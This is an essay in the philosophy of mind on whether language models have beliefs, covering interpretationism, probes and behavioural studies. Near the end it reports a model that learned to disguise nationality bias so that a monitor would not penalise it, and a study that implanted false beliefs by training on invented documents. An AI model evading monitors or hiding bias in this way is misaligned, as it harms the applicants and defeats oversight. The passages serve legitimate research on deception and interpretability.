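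Devitt and Rey are right that Boghossian hasn't derived a contradiction from eliminativism alone, but nobody who denies all content has given a workable account of what they are doing when they deny it. Rosenberg suggests that his book works by rearranging readers' neural circuits so that accurate information replaces inaccurate information. But information is accurate only if it matches what it is about, so his account relies on the aboutness he is trying to eliminate. Hutto and Myin avoid this problem by allowing that sentences have content.

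### Original and borrowed meaning

John Searle accepted that thoughts have content but denied that machines have it in the same way. A shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so Searle called its intentionality derived. The shopper's thought about milk has original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. In his view, a chess computer has only derived intentionality, like the list.

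Dennett replied in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) with the example of a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. It goes into a certain state whenever it detects one, and if a worthless metal disc produces that state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the owners then move it to Panama because it also accepts the local quarter-balboa. The state now means "quarter-balboa", and the machine makes a mistake if an American quarter produces it, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Everyone can agree that this meaning comes from the owners' purposes.

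Dennett then imagined someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry their frozen body until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for hundreds of years, so it will need to form plans of its own that its builder can't foresee. Searle would have to say that the robot's states have only derived intentionality, because someone built it for their own purposes. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe our bodies as survival machines for our genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours, and that we got it from natural selection.

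This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a designed thing can't have thoughts of its own. But natural selection has no purposes, so our thoughts can't get their meaning from it the way a shopping list gets its meaning from the shopper. Selection does give us functions, and Millikan uses functions of this kind to explain how original intentionality could arise. A realist about belief can therefore accept Dennett's account of where our intentionality came from.

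The realist may be less happy with an example Dennett added in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), in which zookeepers move some frogs to a place without flies and feed them by launching pellets past them. At first the frogs' state still seems to mean "fly". After many generations in which only good pellet-catchers survive, it seems to mean "pellet". Dennett thought there was no exact moment at which the meaning changed, and no need for one.

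Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles producing an exact replica of himself, which he called Swampman. If content depends on past selection, a replica of Ann that formed this way a minute ago has no beliefs, even while reaching for an umbrella. Most people find that hard to accept. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions are a poor guide here, just as people in 1700 might have found it natural to suppose that water could exist without H₂O. Shea's theory makes the result less extreme, because Swampman starts to acquire functions once he has learned from his surroundings and survived in them for a while.

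### Words without a mind

Language models produce sentences that look meaningful, whether or not the models have thoughts. But an ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls on a beach hasn't used a sentence, and a language model might be no different. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the models' sentences really are meaningful.

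Grindrod concedes that a model trained only to predict text doesn't meet Millikan's conditions for mental content. The model would do equally well with an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so this training doesn't connect it to the world. But Millikan also has a theory of words, which says that people keep copying a way of using words because speakers and hearers both benefit from the usual response. "It is raining" stays in use partly because it tends to give hearers true beliefs about the weather. An utterance gets its meaning by being part of this history of copying, whatever the speaker has in mind.

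Grindrod argues that a language model's output belongs to the same history. By analysing a huge number of texts, the model becomes sensitive to why people use a word where they do, and those reasons help explain why it produces the word. The ant's words don't belong to that history, because the ant traced them by coincidence. The output of a program that chose each word based only on the one before it wouldn't belong either, because the program would probably not be sensitive to people's reasons for using the word.

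Models also go through further training, in which people may reward answers they judge to be true. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggested in 2023 that this could give a model's inner states functions that involve the world, which mental content requires. Grindrod thought it odd that such a marginal step could give a model content it otherwise lacked. But in Millikan's theory, content depends on what selection or learning preserved, and even brief training can preserve something new. The step is also no longer marginal, since developers now train models extensively on whether their answers are correct and their programs work.

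Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Grindrod's argument can't justify ascribing mental properties to models, even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to them. They are right, and the point fits Grindrod's own separation of words from thoughts. If a model writes "It will rain tomorrow", the sentence can be about rain without the model believing anything. To find out whether something in the model plays the role of a belief that it will rain, we have to examine its behaviour and its internal activity. One way to examine the internal activity is with truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to use that activity to tell true statements from false ones.

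## Predicting AI systems by the beliefs ascribed to them

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that saying a machine believes something is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful if it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it.

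### A thermostat with three beliefs

McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

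McCarthy granted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he chose the example partly to provoke. But the ascribed beliefs are the same for thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms. Talk of beliefs can also help with repairs. When his house was too hot upstairs, McCarthy asked whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or another wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, because the fault was a stuck valve that kept a controller from shutting off the hot water.

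He thought ascribing beliefs would be more useful for complex programs, even when we have their complete code. We usually can't observe a program's state at a given moment, and simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow.

McCarthy's standards for a good set of ascribed beliefs resemble Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, change in response to observations, and be fairly consistent. They should also make sense of what the machine does and communicates, given its goals. There should be as few of them as possible, which ensures that no beliefs are ascribed to stones. McCarthy compared finding such a set to breaking a cipher. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short.

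A thermostat does so little that more than one set of beliefs can explain its behaviour. McCarthy first ascribed three beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also suggested ascribing one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and wasn't sure which version was better. I prefer the second, because a theory of belief needs to separate what a system takes to be true from what it aims for. The same reading of 20 degrees turns the heat on if someone has set the dial to 23, and off if they have set it to 17. Watt's governor has no such separation. But the thermostat can use its reading for only one purpose, whereas Maria can use her belief about when the shop shuts for many.

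Researchers still disagree about whether to call a thermostat an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) suggests that a theory of agency should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like one, even if it lacks something real agents have.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between a mechanical description and a goal-seeking one into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One description treats the triangle as a device, whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. The other treats it as an agent that is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

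P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

| Path | Better description | How many times as probable it makes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 100,000 |
| Makes 100 random moves | Device | About 12 |

For the second path, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or about 0.999. When the triangle followed the walls, a simple rule about turning at walls predicted its path far better than the explanation an observer might have given, that the triangle wanted to avoid them.

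A thermostat is a borderline case because a description of its mechanism is about as short as one that ascribes beliefs to it. A network trained to play Go may only react to the board, but "it wants to win" is far shorter than a complete list of its internal settings. This is close to Dennett's view that a pattern is real if it gives a shorter description.

The answer also depends on the observer. The agent description includes the best route to each balloon, which someone has to calculate. Orseau and colleagues noticed that if we penalise device descriptions for the computing they need, but not agent descriptions, everything may look like an agent. They suggested penalising goals more heavily to compensate, and called the result a subjective probability. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents even in principle, since we can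 generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method had been tried only on small grids. A more serious limitation for the question of belief is that every agent the researchers considered for the triangle had a correct map, so the agents differed in what they wanted and how often they slipped, but not in what they believed. The general theory allows for agents with mistaken beliefs about the world, but the experiments didn't include any.

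### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested belief more directly, by testing whether a single hidden number, inferred from some of a language model's answers about a case, would predict its other answers about the same case. Statisticians call such a number a latent variable because they infer it from observations instead of observing it.

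Nine models worked through 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials for two versions of a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

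Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. One of the decisions was simply whether to screen the patient (or its equivalent in the other domains), and the remaining 12 came in matched sets of three. One of the patients was a 70-year-old man who reported no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. If *p* is the probability that he has kidney disease, these three prompts amount to the same problem:

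| What the prompt specifies | When "yes" is the better answer |
|---|---|
| Screen him if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | *p* is at least 1/3 |
| Failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | 2*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/3 |
| A bet wins 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 if he doesn't | 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 1/3 |

A model that assigns a probability of 0.4 should therefore recommend screening him in the first two cases and accept the bet in the third, where its expected gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. A model that assigns 0.25 should answer "no" in all three.

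Real answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Smolin and Wilder linked the hidden number *z* to the chance of a "yes" with this formula:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). For each prompt, α and β together fix the tipping point, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β fixes how sharply the answers change around it. Suppose that two models both have their tipping point at one-third, but β is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Their chances of recommending screening would be:

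| Hidden number *z* | β = 4 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 76% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 75% |

The first model acts almost as if it were following a rule, while the second only tends in the right direction. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger language models behaved more like the first.

They also required β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the result would mean little, because a flexible enough formula can produce any behaviour from one number.

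### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often the formula correctly ranked two cases in which the model had answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60% to 90% of the variance in those models' answers. Predictions for weak models scored much lower.

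A second hidden number didn't improve the predictions, and neither did more flexible curves.

These shares of variance are far higher than the 17% to 28% psychologists report for intentions and behaviour in people, but the comparison isn't fair. The models made hypothetical decisions about the same facts each time, whereas Maria has to get out of bed and run several days after stating her intention. The models also answered many questions about each case, which reduces the effect of any one odd answer.

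The most informative test used kinds of prompt that the formula had never been fitted to. For this test, Smolin and Wilder set the tipping point τ from the instructions and used the same α and β for every framing:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

They fitted the formula on two of the framings, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted answers to the third, the bets. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted answers in the third, then predicted answers when both the framing and the domain were new. For the best models, the ranking scores stayed close to 1 and the formula explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models became much worse.

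This matters because *z* stands for what the model takes to be likely, while τ stands for what it has reason to do, given the payoffs. Adams and Dickinson separated the two in rats by making the food unpleasant. Here, when the experimenters changed the payoffs, the strong models' decisions changed much as they should if *z* had stayed the same. Because the payoffs came from the prompts, the experiment shows that these models can act on aims they are given, but it doesn't show what aims they have when they are given none.

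For the best models, a single question asking for a probability can measure the number almost as well as 16 prompts. The answer to that question had over 90% as much predictive power above chance as all the other answers combined. For example, if chance is 0.50 and the other answers together scored 0.90, a stated probability that scored 0.87 on its own would have 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of their predictive power. Weak models' stated probabilities were less predictive. Their tipping points also depended on the wording, and they were often more reluctant to say "yes" when the prompt described the choice as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

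### What the number might be

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. They tested only behaviour, and only in single decisions about yes-or-no questions. The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write out an estimate of 40%, compare it with the 33.3% in the instructions, and recommend screening. The coherence would then come partly from the text it had just written, and we couldn't tell whether any lasting state inside it played the role of the belief.

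Another possibility is that the number describes the patient rather than the model. Two good doctors who have never met will agree that some patients are at high risk, so we could often predict one doctor's decisions from the other's. An interpretationist can accept this, since Dennett's method starts by assuming that a system believes the truths available to it. But a realist wants evidence of a state that belongs to this system and could differ from what the facts support.

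In their branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case five times, without asking it to commit to a number, and then asked it for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. They did this for 30 cases in each domain, with two models. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. For example, when the question was whether a player called Jamie was a werewolf, the answers might cluster around 30% after one piece of reasoning and around 50% after another.

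Decisions and stated probabilities were also generally easier to predict from one another when both followed the same piece of reasoning. The facts of the case were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference.

### The model or the conversation

The branching experiment also makes it harder to say what has the belief. A trained model is a fixed set of numerical settings, and thousands of people may use it at once. Each conversation adds its own text, which can lead the same model to different conclusions. *tools agents and sycophantic things*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author had assumed that the intentional stance applies to a single chat, then realised that others apply it to other things, such as the whole model. Smolin and Wilder cite Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's *Where is the mind?* (2026) in connection with a third candidate, the model while it plays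 a particular character.

I don't think we have to choose one of these for every belief. What a model learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, will usually show up in any conversation, so we can predict its answers without knowing which conversation we are in. A verdict on Jamie belongs to a particular conversation, because the same model may have reached a different verdict in another. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this division, since answers that followed a different piece of reasoning still had some predictive value, though usually less.

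Whether we ascribe a belief to a model as a whole or only to the model in a particular conversation matters when we accuse it of lying. Suppose a model asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another. If the belief belongs to the model as a whole, one of the statements looks insincere. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, in which case both statements may be honest. Similarly, a person who reads a false report on Monday and a correction on Tuesday can contradict herself without lying.

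### Betting against a stated belief

Earlier experiments showed much less coherence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their first test used a fair coin and a betting market that gave heads a 25% chance. A dollar bet on heads would return four dollars half the time, so a bettor who cares only about average winnings should bet everything on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did so.

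The researchers then used real forecasting questions. They asked each model how likely an event was, and separately asked it to bet on the event at the market's odds and in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not.

The models may have revised their estimates when they saw the market's odds, which were in the betting prompt but not in the question about confidence. But that can't easily explain bets on the wrong side. If a model's estimate was 70% and the market's was 30%, moving halfway to the market's would bring it to 50%, which is still above 30%, so "yes" would still be the better bet.

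However, the direction of each model's bets stayed much the same (a correlation of about 90%) when Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about how to value money. Something stable seems to have guided the bets, but the models' stated confidence was a bad measure of it.

The models did somewhat better in two other tests. One gave them a search tool that reliably answered trivia questions, which they were supposed to use only if they were unsure. Most used it more when they were less confident, but the link was moderate, and almost absent for some models. In the other test, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to stand by the answers they were more confident in, but this link was also moderate. Models whose confidence was more accurate were hardly more consistent in acting on it.

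*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar failure when wrong answers carried a penalty. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to show when they should decline to answer, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that confidence reports may reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. If so, they would be a poor guide to correctness but could still help us predict whether the model will stick to its answer.

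### Knowing more than it states

A model could also bet sensibly and still leave information out of its stated probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check this without assuming anything about the model's preferences. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and that number sums up everything it has gathered about them, its decisions shouldn't help us tell which of them are ill. If the patients it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the others in the group, its decisions contain information that the number left out.

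Yamin and colleagues tried this with four medical tasks and four models, counting GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning as two. In all 16 combinations they detected some information in the decisions beyond what the stated probability gave, though usually only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. They also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly failed to in only one.

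Yamin and colleagues prove mathematically that a model that passes both tests behaves just like some roughly rational agent that has the belief the model reports. But a skilled deceiver might pass too, so passing wouldn't prove that the model has that belief.

Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of diabetes. In later answers, it gives a 30% chance if his blood sugar is high, a 10% chance if it isn't, and a 70% chance that it is high. These later answers imply an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 24%, rather than 20%. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' errors of this kind were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the data. The models that acted most consistently on their stated probabilities didn't necessarily make smaller errors. Smolin and Wilder also cite work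 by Chacha Chen and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that language models "are not (consistently) Bayesian".

How much this counts against belief depends on what belief requires. People also break the rules of probability, for instance by judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, and we don't conclude that they lack beliefs. On Lewis's account, a state can be a belief even if it breaks some of the rules we associate with belief. Betting against one's own estimate is a worse failure than breaking the rules of probability, because guiding action is a central part of belief's role.

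Smolin and Wilder disagree with the earlier studies less than it seems. Pal and colleagues treated a model's stated confidence as its belief and asked whether the model acted on it, while Smolin and Wilder treated stated confidence as one imperfect measurement and asked whether something else better explained all the answers together. Smolin and Wilder also tested newer models and put all the evidence in the prompt, whereas Pal's forecasting questions left the models to find their own reasons. Stronger models probably are more coherent, since Smolin and Wilder found that trend among the models they compared on identical tasks. But nobody has repeated the forecasting bets with the newer models, so we don't know how far the improvement extends. Bryan Wilder helped to write both the Smolin and Yamin papers, so those two are not independent.

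### Should anyone talk this way?

Some researchers would rather avoid belief terms for language models altogether. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan warned that when a bare model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked it which words are likely to come next. Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng argued in 2026 that research on these models would benefit from looking beyond comparisons with humans. Freire and colleagues worry that even ordinary grammar misleads us, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" treats the program as a speaker.

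They propose the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. The worry is reasonable, since people in the 1960s credited a simple chatbot, ELIZA, with understanding and empathy. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend ascribing mental states to language models, reply that the impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with today's models. Freire and colleagues answer that a lasting impression may only be a stronger illusion.

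An impression proves little, however long it lasts, but Smolin and Wilder didn't rely on one. They wrote down a formula and used it to predict answers it hadn't been fitted to. The predictions could have failed, and for the weak models they largely did. On the interpretationist view, which they quote from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has beliefs if its actions can be predicted well enough in this way, though a realist will want more than successful prediction.

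Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply to two common arguments against ascribing minds to language models. One is that a model which fails when someone slightly rewords a problem never understood it, just as we suspect a student of memorising answers if she does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often say "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

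This is Fodor's defence of rules with exceptions, and it has the same weakness. It works when we can check the other cause, as we can with the chunks, but less well for the bets, because the coin test showed that most of the models could pick the right side of a bet once they had a probability.

The other argument appeals to how the models came about. Shanahan's warning is an example, if we take it to mean that a system trained to predict words can't do anything more. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think such arguments settle the matter either, because a process that selects for one thing can produce another. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and it produced some that could play chess. Their modest position is that we may ascribe undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to language models unless we find a reason not to, but should be much more careful about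 consciousness.

Motives are harder to ascribe than beliefs about a patient. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. We could say that it wanted to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people, much as a dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it let out, without any view about what its owner will think.

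To decide between these explanations, we would have to change what the model has reason to believe about the monitor and see whether its summaries change. The first explanation would gain support if they became openly biased as soon as the model learned that nobody was checking, and the second would if they stayed the same. Smith and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable deceiver could be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour, which is why many researchers hope to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that such methods are too fragile to detect deception unless researchers ground them in the models' behaviour.

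## Looking for beliefs inside neural networks

Researchers who try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity assume that the activity contains beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain no beliefs, even when they answer questions correctly. They concluded that if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs, but they thought it was too early to say whether it does.

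### Sixteen propositions in seventy-three numbers

Their argument starts from a feature of folk psychology that they call propositional modularity. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separate inner states with contents, and assumes that one can cause a thought or action while another plays no part. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Suppose, too, that a butler tells Inspector Clouseau he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

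Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to classify sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. They encoded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The sixteen input units fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. Training adjusted 68 connections and 5 biases (fixed amounts added to a unit's input) until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

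The network has stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. Each of the 73 numbers helps encode many propositions, and many of the numbers contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether "Dogs have fur" played a role when the network answered a question about cats. They also trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition.

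They added that countless networks could store "Dogs have fur" without sharing any feature that a theory of connections could describe. People who believe that dogs have fur would then be a group like weeds, which exist even though no biological feature sets them apart from other plants. The case for eliminating beliefs therefore has to rest on the claim that beliefs can't act separately.

One might identify a belief with the pattern of activity in the four hidden units, which differs for each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas people have many beliefs at once, even while they sleep. Identifying the belief with a lasting tendency to produce the pattern would solve that problem, but they argued that these tendencies are not separate causes, because the same connections produce all of them.

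### Can shared connections hold separate beliefs?

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in 1994 that a network can use connections that several beliefs share without activating all of those beliefs, and they offered a network as a counterexample. A simpler network with two connections, of strengths 4 and 2, shows how this is possible. It multiplies each input by the strength of its connection and adds the results, so the input (1, 1) gives 6 and the input (1, −1) gives 2. Both connections contribute to both outputs, so neither stores one output by itself.

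But we can split the strengths (4, 2) into (3, 3) and (1, −1). The part (3, 3) produces the answer 6 and adds nothing to the answer 2, since 3 − 3 = 0. The part (1, −1) produces the answer 2 and adds nothing to the answer 6, since 1 − 1 = 0. If we subtract (1, −1), the network loses the answer 2 and keeps the answer 6, just as Henry forgot only about his keys.

Real networks rarely divide so neatly, but the example shows that shared connections can still store separate items. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their network might contain a hidden code of this sort, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to find one.

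Dennett doubted that such networks could ever handle thousands of propositions. Language models show that they can, since they are neural networks trained by adjusting connections and can answer questions about far more than a few thousand facts. His other reply, from 1991, has held up better. He distinguished the craft of predicting people from people's theory of why it works. In his view, propositional modularity belongs to the theory, so discoveries about the brain could refute it without making the craft any less useful.

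That reply would affect more than our theory of what is in people's heads. Suppose a manager had two reasons for dismissing someone, one lawful and one not. A court may need to know which reason led him to do it, and that is the same kind of question as the one about Clouseau. If such questions never had answers, we would also have to change how we judge people.

### Training and reading a truth probe

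Researchers now search language models for something like the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues asked for. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of thousands of numbers, which it changes step by step through dozens of layers. A truth probe is a separate, much simpler program that takes one of these lists and estimates whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers usually train it as follows:

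1. They give the model hundreds of short statements that they know to be true or false.
2. They record the model's activity at the end of each statement, in one chosen layer.
3. They find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They use the same weights on statements the probe has not met.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and training gave the weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The probe's score would be *s* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1, which it would turn into a probability with the formula

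P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

If a statement produces the activity (1.5, 0.5), the score is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If another produces (0.5, 1.2), the score is −1.2 and the probability is 23%. The probe receives only the activity, not the words of the statement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes a claim she is thinking about.

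### What a probe has to show

A probe that sorts statements correctly may have found something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, cover combinations of statements, and don't change when someone rewords a statement |
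| Uniformity | One way of reading the activity works for every subject, from cities to numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output |

Requiring accuracy is similar to applying the principle of charity, since an interpreter also starts from questions whose answers are obvious. But accuracy is not enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

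Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe shouldn't rate both "even" and "odd" as very likely. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to find a probe without labelling any statements as true or false. But many other properties are coherent too. "Most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to check online" both behave much like "this is true" on ordinary factual questions.

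Likelihood is an especially hard alternative explanation to rule out, because developers first train language models to predict text. People write "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than "Paris is the capital of Spain", so a probe could tell the two apart by how expected they are. To separate truth from likelihood, researchers need true statements that people seldom write and false ones that they often write. The problem is worst for disputed questions, such as whether people have free will, where a probe would be most useful but there is no agreed answer to check it against.

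Researchers can apply the standard of use to a neural network by changing its internal activity and observing what it does. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and built probes that read from its activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity so that the probe's reading of a piece went from black to white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network was using the information the probe had read.

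Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder have since found more order in models' behaviour than that doubt suggests, but we can't tell from their single number whether anything inside a model corresponds to it.

### Implanting a false belief

If beliefs are real states of a network, researchers should be able to create one and observe its effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of making a language model believe 24 false claims, one at a time. The first was to present the claim as fact in a prompt. The second was to edit chosen connections in the network directly, for example to change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written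 as if the claim were true and mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They then looked for three signs of belief. To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. Finally, they used truth probes to compare the model's activity on the claim with its activity on real facts.

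The edited model did badly throughout, often picking up one consequence of the claim without the rest. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar limitation in an earlier experiment, in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model would advise someone who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

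The prompted model used the false claim widely, and a standard truth probe usually classified the claim as true, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues concluded that the model had not believed the claim. I think that goes too far. A person may believe something a stranger tells them and still drop it at the first objection, so dropping a claim easily is better evidence of a weak belief than of no belief.

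Training on documents worked best, though the result depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the model stand by it? | Could a stricter probe pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
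| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained a probe on all but one of the 60 claims and tested it on the one left out. Including true implanted claims stopped the probe from succeeding merely by detecting that a claim was implanted. They warn that the model may still believe a claim the probe can pick out. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to traces of this difference.

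Prompting the model to reason for longer made almost no difference. One model trained on the cake claim included the usual advice of 350°F in its reasoning, but still gave 450°F as its answer.

The model trained on the false law of gravity behaved less consistently. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, but under the false law, an inverse cube law, it would cut the force to an eighth. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could say that the law was false.

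The model seems to have had a state that functioned in some ways like a belief. It was doing more than repeating its training when it estimated how many planets astronomers would find. Maria can use her belief that the shop shuts at five to plan, answer a question or correct a misprinted sign. The model could use the state that led it to apply an inverse cube law in calculation, but not always in criticism. Stich's account of belief predicts that we will hesitate over whether to call such a state a belief, because the model resembles us only in part.

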